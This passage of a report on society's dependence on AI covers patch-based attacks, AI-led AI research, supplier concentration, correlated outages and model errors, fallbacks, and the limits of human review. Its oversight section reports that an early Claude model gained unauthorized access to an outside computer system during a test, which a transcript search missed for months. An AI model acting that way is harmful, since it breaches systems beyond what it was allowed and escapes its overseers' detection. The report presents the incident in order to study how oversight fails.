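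Even a prompt repair can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Suppose 1,000 organizations use a program, and 100 of them install a repair each day after its release. If attackers need eight days to build a working attack from the change, 200 organizations are still exposed when the attack is ready. If AI cuts that time to one day, 900 are still exposed. Defenders may therefore find a flaw first and repair it perfectly, yet leave most users in more danger than before.

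Automatic updates would close most of this gap, but they spread mistakes as quickly as fixes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. We think AI will probably help defenders of well-funded software that updates itself, since they can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. The same tools do little for a hospital whose scanner is no longer updated by its maker, and attackers can use them to find flaws in that scanner.

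### AI that helps build AI

AI companies use some of the software they maintain to produce the next generation of AI models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that in August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

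IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a six-step scale. The finding that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development therefore depends on an AI's ratings, and a slightly too loose standard for what counts as leading a task could raise the figure considerably.

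Most of the tasks in a research project involve preparing data, running experiments and fixing code, and only a few involve coming up with ideas. So even if the 26% figure is accurate, Claude could be leading that many tasks without supplying any of the ideas. This would help explain why Anthropic's research was less than twice as fast in August, since people would still have to supply the ideas and choose between them.

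The share is likely to keep rising, because Anthropic's business depends on it. Each version of Claude helps to build the next, a process Anthropic calls "closing the loop" in its prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as the company's core business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

### Does anyone understand the code?

Programmers used to understand most new code because they had to write it, and a colleague often learned it by reviewing it. It is now less certain that either of them understands it. At a company studied by He et al., AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by the end of the study period. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI took over much of the reviewing.

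*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar change in a different set of pull requests. Human reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand lines as they did in early 2024. Comments also fell on code that showed no sign of AI, perhaps because reviewers had less time for everything or because some AI-written code went undetected. The number of comments doesn't show whether people understand the code, since a reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to say.

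In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, gave 52 mostly junior developers a task that required unfamiliar programming tools, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code. Shen told Scientific American that the aim should be to use AI to deepen mental effort, not to avoid it.

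The experiment was small and tested people learning something new, so experienced developers might lose less. Studies of working code have had mixed results. He and colleagues cite a study by Martin-Lopez and others that found AI assistants weaken developers' understanding of their code. They also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and others, in which developers had no more trouble changing code that someone else had written with AI than code written without it. Both findings could be right, because code can be clear even if its author has never read it.

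The Bun rewrite avoided much of this problem by closely copying the old program's structure. Sumner did not read all of the new code but says anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. That will become less true as the team reorganizes the program to suit Rust.

People relied on software they did not understand long before AI. In April 2020, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because a surge in unemployment claims had overwhelmed the state's old computers. An AI model could have helped, since it can read old code and explain it within minutes. AI may therefore help some organizations understand their software better than they did before.

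However, a model can't explain a reason that nobody wrote down. Suppose an insurer's program skips one check for babies less than 30 days old, because newborns don't yet have their own policy numbers. An agent told to simplify the program removes this exception, which no test covers. The program still passes every test, but the insurer starts refusing claims for newborns. The programmer who added the exception might have caught the mistake, but only if they still worked there and somebody had asked them to review the change.

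## Which functions depend on the fewest suppliers?

An insurer can choose from many AI tools to maintain its claims software, but those tools depend on a smaller number of suppliers. The tool probably uses a foundation model from one of a few developers. The model runs in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud company. The data centre's chips come from a designer such as Nvidia, which pays another company to manufacture them using machines that only one firm in the world sells.

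### Who supplies each layer

The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. It has competitors in older kinds of chip-making equipment.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes chips to other companies' designs. Its share of this contract manufacturing reached 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 66% two years earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung came second with 6%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives another firm's estimate for the second quarter, very close to Counterpoint's 73%.

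The research group Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put the figure at about three fifths in November. Google and Amazon designed much of the rest.

Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of the cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. These shares cover all cloud services, including ordinary websites and storage. Ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

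The evidence on foundation models is older and less consistent. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that Anthropic had 32% of business use in mid-2025, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% and Meta's Llama models 9%. But a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Part of the difference could be that the first survey measured use and the second measured spending. Both surveys also come from investment firms that have invested in the company they ranked first. Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) points out, and a16z has invested in OpenAI.

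There is no comparable figure for finished products, because an acne app, a coding agent and a hiring tool don't compete with one another.

### How to measure concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares. It ranges from nearly 0, for a market with many tiny suppliers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

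Suppose ten companies sell software that drafts letters for benefits offices, and each has a tenth of the market. Five of the products use model A, three use model B and two use model C. All three models run in the same company's cloud.

| Layer | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Ten companies with 10% each | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Foundation models | 50%, 30% and 20% | 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800 |
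| Cloud computing | 100% | 10,000 |

A benefits office that bought two of these products as a precaution would still depend on one cloud company. The office might not know this, because the sellers have little reason to advertise whose model they use or where it runs.

For contract chip manufacture, TSMC's 75% share contributes 5,625. The next four companies add 86 and the many small ones almost nothing, so the index is about 5,700. In cloud computing, the three largest companies contribute 1,293 and all the others about 65, for a total of about 1,360. The index for chip manufacture is more than three times the US threshold, while the index for cloud computing is below it.

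The measured concentration of chip manufacturing depends on how the market is defined. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes companies making chips of their own design, and expects TSMC to have 44% of that market in 2026. Even under this definition, TSMC alone would add 1,936 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of companies' squared market shares. A narrower definition would be more useful for AI, because TSMC's customers include Nvidia, its competitor AMD, and Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips. A cloud company that replaces its Nvidia chips with Google's has changed designers but probably still depends on the same factories.

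The cloud figure is also an imperfect measure of dependence. The cloud rankings list Anthropic as a supplier with 2% of the market, although it rents most of its hardware from larger companies in the same rankings. A hospital that keeps all its systems with Amazon depends on Amazon completely, whatever Amazon's share of the world market. In *Outage Chaos*, Mir (2026) argues that the internet will not withstand one company's outage until customers rely less on a few cloud firms.

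### AI companies that invest in one another

Market shares count suppliers as separate companies, but many AI companies have invested in one another. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, examined 1,246 AI firms. From 2021 to 2025, 55.2% of the investment these firms received, by value, came from other AI firms. Deals in other AI firms made up 28.7% of the value of all deals in which these firms invested.

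Frost and colleagues call an investment circular if the two firms also did business with each other at any time in those five years. Circular deals made up 16.1% of the deals between AI firms but 46.4% of their value, so they were on average about four and a half times as large as the other deals. In 64% of circular relationships, the investor supplied the company it invested in. In the others, a customer invested in its supplier, or each firm sold something to the other.

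The 46.4% overstates how much suppliers and customers invest in one another. If a chip designer contributes $1 billion to a customer's $10 billion funding round, all $10 billion counts as circular, because the data don't include what each investor paid. The definition also covers firms that would have traded with each other without the investment.

Such deals can make good business sense. A supplier can see more easily than a bank how fast a customer's use of its product is growing, and a customer may invest in a supplier to secure scarce chips. But the bulletin warns that circular investment creates risks for the wider economy and makes the industry more opaque.

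Nvidia and OpenAI are the best-known example. As Parekh reports in *AI* (2026), Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI. An OpenAI data centre in Ohio will use only Nvidia's chips, and in August Nvidia promised the project credit support worth over $100 billion. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang wrote at the time that OpenAI had committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia servers by 2030.

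This adds a kind of dependence that the index does not measure. If OpenAI earned much less than it expected, it might order fewer chips, and Nvidia could simultaneously lose sales, part of its investment and some of the money behind the credit support. Nvidia's other customers would then have a weaker supplier, even if they had never used an OpenAI product.

Long contracts can also tie companies together. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz, and Parekh calculates that about half involves Google's chips. Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells models that compete with Claude. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If many did, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing.

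### Signs of competition

Market shares at the upper layers can change quickly. Menlo Ventures found that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Amazon lost three percentage points of the cloud market and Google gained three. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that the combined share of the three largest cloud companies rose slowly from 61% to 63% between 2023 and 2025. It has since fallen back to about 61%.

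The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported in November that smaller rivals were also winning over some of Nvidia's customers. OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips despite Nvidia's investment, and Oracle will start renting them out in 2027.

In early 2026, Intel and Samsung both released chips made with the newest manufacturing process, 2-nanometre, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC's share still rose by two percentage points in the third quarter.

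Many firms use more than one developer's models. In a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* also describes companies using Claude alongside OpenAI's models. However, a company that uses one developer's model for programming and another's for customer service still depends on a single supplier for each job.

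Prices suggest that model developers compete hard and that the chip factories they all rely on compete much less. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. The supply of computing for agents is also growing fast. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew much faster than the raw power of the chips, which increased 2.6 times. But TSMC has raised its prices for manufacturing chips by more than 5%, according to Zeng.

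Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best protection against dependence on a single developer. If the developer raises its prices or goes out of business, a bank that has downloaded the model can keep using it. The best open models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, but most businesses have not taken up this option. In 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*, open models had only 12% of business use, and Meta's models made up two thirds of that. A bank that runs its own copy still needs chips, so it still depends on chipmakers and their suppliers.

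### Ranking the six functions

The ranking below covers only the part of each function that AI performs. It is based mainly on the products and models people use, because the advanced AI chips behind all six functions come from much the same factories.

| Rank | Function | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most concentrated) | Information routing | Google dominates web search, and it and Meta own several of the largest feeds |
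| 2 | Upkeep | Three developers supply most of the models businesses use for coding |
| 3 | Memory | A few models and search engines supply the answers, but many organizations hold the documents |
| 4 | Coordination | One company can dominate a market such as ride-hailing, but different companies dominate different markets |
| 5 | Resource allocation | A few card networks screen payments for fraud, but many banks, funds and grid operators use their own models |
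| 6 (least concentrated) | Decision | Agencies, employers and armed forces buy from many vendors or build their own systems |

Information routing ranks first, narrowly ahead of upkeep. For upkeep, 42neurons reports that Anthropic has 54% of business use of coding models, OpenAI about 21% and Google about 11%, which gives an index of at least 3,480. These are also Menlo Ventures' figures, so Anthropic's share may be too high. For information routing, a US court found in 2024 that Google handled nearly 90% of general web searches in the United States, which alone would give an index of about 8,000. The function as a whole is less concentrated than that because it also includes feeds, television and news sites. We still put it first because Google also provides the model that writes its search summaries, the data centres and the chip designs, and a separate index for each layer would not show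 this overlap.

Resource allocation and decision rank low partly because they still rely on many older and smaller models. A program that scores loan applications may run on an ordinary office server without advanced AI chips. As banks and public agencies replace such programs with products built on foundation models, both functions will come to depend on the same few developers as upkeep does.

People may have no choice of supplier even when a function ranks low. In WISeR, the US pilot that reviews Medicare treatments, six companies each cover one state. If they all handled the same number of requests, the pilot's index would be about 1,670, below the US threshold. But a doctor in Ohio has to deal with Innovaccer, so the index for that doctor's patients is 10,000.

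## What would take over if the AI were withdrawn?

Innovaccer planned to approve every Medicare request in Ohio until its software was ready. Patients would not have had to wait, but nobody would have reviewed the requests. Most organizations that rely on AI hope for a better fallback, such as another AI provider, the older software that the AI replaced, or people who can do the work.

### Three chatbots fail on the same morning

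ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on September 3, 2026. Each fails fairly often, but Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) give the times and the companies' explanations.

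| Service | Time of disruption (UTC) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 to 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | From 13:30, for about three and a half hours | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex | 14:43 to 15:17, and again later | A routing error, for the first period |

All three services therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. Some requests got through, and by 15:25 only two Claude models were still failing, according to Anthropic's updates, as copied in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not report an incident.

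The companies have not identified a common cause, though the Claude and Grok outages may have shared one. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologized to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. But SpaceXAI did not say which of its buildings failed, and ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic also gets computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

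Other outages show more clearly how a shared supplier can disrupt several services at once. In November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network delivers about a fifth of the world's websites, failed for about five and a half hours. ChatGPT went down and Claude reportedly had problems too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Switching from one chatbot to the other that day might not have helped.

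On July 23, 2026, ChatGPT had problems for nearly seven hours after network maintenance went wrong at one of its infrastructure providers. OpenAI reported that after the service had begun to recover, the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic disrupted the network again.

A failure at one company can also overload another. If two providers of equal size each run at 70% of capacity, neither can absorb all of the other's customers, because demand would reach 140% of its capacity. When ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all went down in June 2024, TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overwhelmed the other two, though it had no proof.

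### How much a second provider helps

Suppose each of two AI services is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If they tend to fail together, that overlap will be longer.

Statisticians measure that tendency with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two services always fail together. If each fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is:

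p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first part is the overlap expected by chance. The second adds a share, r, of the largest possible extra overlap. When r is 1, the second service is down whenever the first one is, so the two parts add up to p.

| Correlation | Chance that both are down | Hours a year without either |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 44 |
| 1 | 1% | 88 |

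With a correlation of 0.5, both services are down about fifty times as often as they would be if they failed independently. When the first service fails, the second has only about an even chance of working. The second provider is still worth having because it halves the time without any AI, but a buyer who assumed independence would expect one hour a year without AI and get almost two days.

The same arithmetic applies to the September outages. If three services were each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would overlap for about 32 seconds a year, so 34 minutes of overlap would take more than sixty years to accumulate on average. But if the Memphis failure hit both Claude and Grok, only ChatGPT's routing error would have to be a coincidence. Two unrelated failures at those rates would overlap for about 53 minutes a year, so 34 minutes would be unremarkable. We think this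 is the most likely explanation, although neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI has confirmed it.

An open-weight model on a business's own computers would have kept working throughout the morning of September 3.

### Different models that make the same mistake

Two AI systems can also go wrong together while both are running normally. Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen examined this risk in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published in November 2026. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) explains that the report distinguishes concentration from correlation, where systems from different suppliers fail in similar ways because they share data, design or assumptions. Correlation is harder to detect because no service goes down. It may appear only as similar complaints or lawsuits against seemingly unrelated companies.

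Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. Zurich has a direct interest in the question because an insurer can cover 1,000 firms safely if a few have a bad year, but not if all of them claim at once. The report therefore suggests watching for higher premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as early signs that AI risks are becoming harder to manage.

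Tests of language models provide the numbers that the interviews lack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time.

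Models from the same company made more similar errors, as expected. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow.

Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will seem to have made the same mistake, and this will happen most often with the best models. The 60% also applies only to questions that both models got wrong, and better models get fewer wrong. As models improve, an office that has a second model check the first may therefore see fewer errors, but the second model will miss many of those that remain.

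Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces and never breaks down. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop.

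Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The firms choose one after the other, in random order. Each firm's own method ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, while an algorithm available to both does so 70% of the time. When a method gets this wrong, it is equally likely to rank the good applicant second or third.

| What the firms use | Chance that firm A hires the good applicant | Chance that firm B does | Chance that either does |
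|---|---|---|---|
| Their own methods | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its own method | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Firm A gains by adopting the algorithm, and firm B then does better by adopting it too. Yet both end up less likely to make a good hire than when they used their own, less accurate methods. If the algorithm ranks a poor applicant first, the firm that chooses second is still using the same faulty ranking. With its own method, it would have assessed the two remaining applicants independently.

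This loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example, sharing it would be better than using separate methods if it ranked the good applicant first more than 76% of the time. The theorem shows that a loss is possible, but in real hiring a shared algorithm could be better or worse than separate methods. For an applicant, though, a second employer with a different method is a kind of fallback, which disappears when both employers use the same method.

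### Going back to older software

Older software often makes a good fallback because it makes different errors. A bank whose fraud model fails can return to fixed rules, such as blocking any large payment from a new country. These rules will probably miss more fraud and stop more honest customers, but payments will keep going through. A social media company can show the newest posts first until its ranking system works again.

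A bank can go back to its old software only if it still has it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a firm that replaces its rules for monitoring transactions with a machine learning model and then shuts the old system down. The payment service then depends completely on the model, though perhaps nobody intended that. Keeping the rules means paying people to update them for new products and new kinds of fraud.

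Old software that a company keeps but neglects can do serious harm. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed a new program on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the new instructions activated a function on the eighth server that the firm had not used for years, and it began sending erroneous orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new program from the other seven servers, which activated the old function on those too. About 45 minutes of trading cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. The program did not involve AI, but any firm that returns to an older system without testing the switch first could make the same mistake.

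### Can people still do the work?

The number of people available to take over matters as much as their skill. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. Software settles 800 of them, and 20 examiners handle the other 200, at ten each. If the software stops, the examiners can still judge claims, but 4,000 will be waiting by the end of a five-day week. The insurer would need 80 more examiners to keep up, and it could not hire and train them in time.

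The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, called adenomas, that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at these centres before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

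That is a fall of six percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall can't be explained by beginners failing to learn. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. For example, the centres performed far more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

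Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI. If lost skill were the only change, we would expect detection with AI to be at least as high as before. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both later figures. We think the study is a good reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

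Controlled experiments that take the AI away can separate these causes better. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which some of nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey used a chatbot when practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that no one could use it for. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers largely avoided this harm. These students were learning something new, as were the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, so the results provide little evidence about whether experts forget what they already know.

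Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 of them to fly a simulated Boeing 747 with less and less automatic help. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read its instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing instrument failures. If the same is true elsewhere, a claims examiner might still fill in forms correctly but struggle to notice that a medical record is incomplete.

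When the AI is better than the person, regular practice without it leads to worse results. Suppose AI raises the share of patients in whom a doctor finds adenomas from 25% to 30%, and the doctor works without it in one examination out of five. For every 100 patients examined, the doctor will then miss adenomas in about one who would have been diagnosed with AI. Simulators avoid this problem by letting pilots practise engine failures safely, but most benefits offices and insurers have nothing like them.

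### When the Pentagon tried to stop using Claude

Governments can withdraw an AI system that works well. By early 2026, the US military was using Claude on classified networks, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

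On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and other agencies that would need time to replace them up to six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks.

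Replacing Claude took much longer than signing a contract with another supplier. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude in the attack on Iran that began the next day. In March, CBS News reported on an internal memo that gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, with exemptions for critical work that had no viable alternative. Even models of similar ability can be hard to exchange, because the military must approve a new model for use with secret data, connect it to existing software and check that instructions written for Claude still produce the right results.

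In late March, a federal judge in California blocked the order and one supply-chain designation, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic illegally for speaking out. But in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. A company that had removed Claude in early March might therefore have been unsure a few weeks later whether the removal had been necessary.

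A political dispute of this kind also makes it harder to choose a fallback. Unlike a technical failure, it may depend on the supplier's policies, so another company whose policies set the same limits could have lost its place for the same reason.

Italy provides better data on ordinary users. Its data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked access there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and estimated that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass such blocks rose, so some people probably recovered by evading the ban.

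The same researchers later studied more than 36,000 programmers and found more mixed effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Both results come from a time when AI wrote far less code, so a ban today could have a much larger effect.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

*The AI Resilience Gap* argues that most AI rules ask whether a system is fair, accurate and well documented, but not whether the service could carry on without it. A bank could satisfy every such rule and still have no way to approve loans if its model supplier went out of business. Shelby proposes that firms list the AI systems behind each important service and sort them by what would happen if they failed:

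- Substitutable: the firm could adopt another model with reasonable effort.
- Degradable: the firm could continue in a reduced form, for example with manual work or fixed rules.
- Irreducible: the firm has no workable fallback, so the service fails with the AI.

A bank's chatbot is degradable if a staffed call centre could take over. If the bank cuts the call centre from 200 people to 20 because the chatbot works well, its contingency plan still lists a fallback, but customers would wait for hours if the chatbot failed. Shelby calls such a fallback "fictional" and argues that firms should treat the dependency as irreducible, however their records classify it. Firms can fix this by practising the switch and keeping enough trained people to make it work.

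Shelby also recommends connecting products to models through a common interface, so that a firm can replace the model without rebuilding the product. This makes switching quicker, but it does not help if the new model makes the same mistakes or runs in the same data centre.

The hardest part of replacing an AI system is sometimes knowing when to switch. UK financial regulators require firms to set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption to an important service that they will accept, and to stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. Firms usually express this as a length of time, so a lending model that slowly becomes less accurate as the bank's customers change can answer every request on time and never breach the limit. Shelby therefore wants firms to limit errors too, and to check them, for instance, by regularly giving the model test cases with known answers. If a bank runs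 200 such cases a week and the number of wrong answers rises from 6 to 20, it can return to its old scoring method before many customers complain.

The proposal is untested and its examples are invented. Its categories depend on judgements that firms have reason to make in their own favour, since admitting that a dependency is irreducible could mean paying for a fallback. Monitoring is also harder when another company runs the model and may change it without notice.

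No bank can see how many others rely on the same supplier, and the UK's rules on critical third parties address this problem. A 2023 law allows the Treasury to designate a company whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then impose resilience standards directly on that company, instead of relying on each bank to negotiate them. Shelby reported in July 2026 that commentators expected the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies. Designation could make an outage less likely or shorter, but it would not create a second supplier, so banks would still need their own fallbacks. The rules protect only the financial system, even if hospitals and councils use the same models.

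### Ranking the six functions

The ranking below orders functions by how well each could continue without AI. The function least able to continue comes first, so a high position again means greater exposure. The order is based on our judgement, because nobody has tested withdrawing AI from a whole function.

| Rank | Function | What would take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least redundant) | Upkeep | Programmers, who could not match the current pace and might not know the newest code |
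| 2 | Resource allocation | Older rules and forecasts, because people are too slow to check each card payment |
| 3 | Decision | Officials and examiners, but often too few of them |
| 4 | Coordination | Simpler software for rides and deliveries, and people doing their own shopping and negotiating |
| 5 | Information routing | Newest-first feeds, simpler search rankings, news sites and television |
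| 6 (most redundant) | Memory | The original documents, which people can still read and search |

We put upkeep first among the functions that would be hardest to sustain without AI, narrowly ahead of resource allocation. Much of resource allocation has a good fallback, since power grids already rely mostly on fixed automatic controls and stock exchanges can pause trading. Programs would also keep running for a while if AI agents stopped maintaining them, but attackers could keep their AI when defenders lost theirs, and the older software that banks and delivery companies would fall back on needs programmers too.

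Decision could move up the list even if the technology doesn't change. Most countries still have judges, doctors and benefits officers who can decide cases themselves, but an agency that leaves posts empty because software handles the routine work gradually loses its fallback. Memory comes last because AI companies have mostly copied documents rather than replaced them. That is less true of recent knowledge, since answers that programmers would once have posted on Stack Overflow may now exist only in private chats.

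## Which functions can people still oversee?

A bank can return to its older scoring method only if somebody notices that the new one has gone wrong. Noticing is the first of four steps in oversight. The overseer must then understand what the system did, judge whether it was right, and intervene in time to prevent harm.

### How each step can fail

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's computer system during a security test, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for about seven months. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed this one. Staff found it in August while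 gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Even if people notice a case, they may not understand it. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits could see that an application had a high risk score, but not why. A reviewer who does understand the case can still judge it badly because they know too little about the subject or trust the software too much.

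People can't intervene in time when a system acts too fast, as when a fraud model blocks a card payment within 50 milliseconds. Intervention also fails when reviewers have too little power. If they can reverse individual refusals but can't change the rule behind them, the same mistake will recur.

A weakness at one step limits the whole process. If reviewers succeed at each of the four steps nine times out of ten, they will correct about 66 of every 100 errors. If their success rate at the judging step drops to three in ten, they will correct about 22, and making the other three steps perfect would raise that only to 30.

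### Checking 20,000 decisions a day

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 20,000 decisions a day, and 20 officials each spend eight hours reviewing them. Each decision then gets about 29 seconds of review. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, the agency would need about 208 reviewers.

In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 20 people could sign 480,000 decisions in an eight-hour day. Cigna replied that the software used in the reviews did simple matching and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

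Organizations rarely publish review times, so there are few newer figures. One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target suggested by the AI system Lavender, though the Israeli military disputes the magazine's account.

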